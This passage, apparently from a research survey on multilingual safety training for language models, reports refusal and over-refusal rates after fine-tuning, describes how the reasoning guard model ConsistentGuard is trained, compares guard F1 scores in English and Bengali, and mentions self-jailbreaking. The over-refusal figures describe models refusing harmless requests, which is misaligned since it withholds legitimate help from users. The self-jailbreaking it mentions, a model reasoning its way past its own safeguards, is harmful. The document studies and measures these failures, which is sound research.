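| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 63% → 50% → 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 84% → 68% → 69% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 83% → 76% → 76% |

Fine-tuning made all three models much safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests. Preference training then undid most of the over-refusal in Llama and all of it in Apertus, but Olmo still refused about seven times as many harmless requests as before. Math scores fell by 7 to 15 points overall, possibly because of the quality of the general instruction data in the mix.

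Safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training set as in those it included. This is encouraging for languages without safety data, though the test prompts share the template format of the training data. The paper doesn't compare training in 44 languages with training on the same amount of English, so English alone might have produced some of the gain in other languages.

### Guard models that reason first

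A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and add a guard model, which checks requests for harm. Most guard models only output a label. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents ConsistentGuard, which writes out its reasoning first. It is a small Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, and its training started from only 1,000 English examples.

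It first learned from a larger model to interpret a request, match it to the safety rules and reach a verdict. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct verdicts and reasoning of a suitable length without repetition. The length reward is

sin(π/2 × L ÷ 512)

where L is the length of the reasoning. The reward peaks at 512 and falls for anything shorter or longer, which keeps the guard from becoming too slow. In the last stage, Chen and colleagues translated the examples into five other languages. Where the guard judged a request correctly in one language but not in another, they trained it to prefer the successful reasoning in both.

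The table compares the F1 scores of four guard models on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. F1 penalises both missed harm and false alarms, and a perfect guard would score 100.

| Guard model | Reasons first | English | Bengali | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | No | 71.18 | 66.46 | 4.72 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | No | 75.83 | 70.35 | 5.48 |
| GuardReasoner (3B) | Yes | 84.23 | 73.85 | 10.38 |
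| ConsistentGuard (3B) | Yes | 84.26 | 73.55 | 10.71 |

The guards that reason did better in both languages than those that don't, but their gaps between the two languages were about twice as wide. Chen and colleagues note that reasoning can widen this gap. The guards also differ in their base models and training data, so reasoning may not be the only cause. On a second benchmark, Llama Guard 3 did slightly better than ConsistentGuard in both English and Bengali.

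The cross-language stage did little to close the gap between Bengali and English. It raised ConsistentGuard's Bengali scores by less than 1 point on both benchmarks. The gap narrowed from 11.9 to 10.7 points on ToxicChat but widened from 6.3 to 6.8 on the other benchmark, where English improved more than Bengali.

ConsistentGuard's training covered all six test languages, so its results don't show how it would handle a new one. *MrGuard* (2025), another guard that reasons, lost much less accuracy in untrained languages than the guards it was compared with. But those languages were French, Hindi and Japanese, which all have plenty of text for pretraining.

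### Which remedies have researchers tested with reasoning on?

The evidence for models that reason before answering comes from deliberative alignment, the multilingual version of STAR-1, and *ACTR*'s training, which rewards answers that match the reasoning trace. Yong and Bach's small set of safety examples also worked with reasoning turned on, but mainly against self-jailbreaking in English. Self-distillation partly belongs with these methods. Its teacher reasons because it is instructed to, and Qwen3-8B learned from it to write safe English reasoning.

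The evidence for refusal training in twelve languages and for training on MSafeTemp comes from ordinary chat models that were trained on answers without safety reasoning. Aziz and colleagues also tested activation steering on models that answer directly. These methods might work less well in a reasoning model, which could start with a strong tendency to refuse and then reason its way to complying. The o1-mini study included Qwen3-8B, which can reason, but doesn't report whether thinking mode was on.

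None of these studies trained a model and then compared the same languages with thinking on and off. Qwen3-8B would be a convenient model to start with, since several of the studies already use it and its thinking mode is easy to turn on and off. Researchers could train it with each method and test both modes in English, Bengali and Swahili, using harmful and harmless requests. They would also need to count invalid replies separately, because otherwise an improvement in the model's Swahili could be mistaken for an improvement in its safety.
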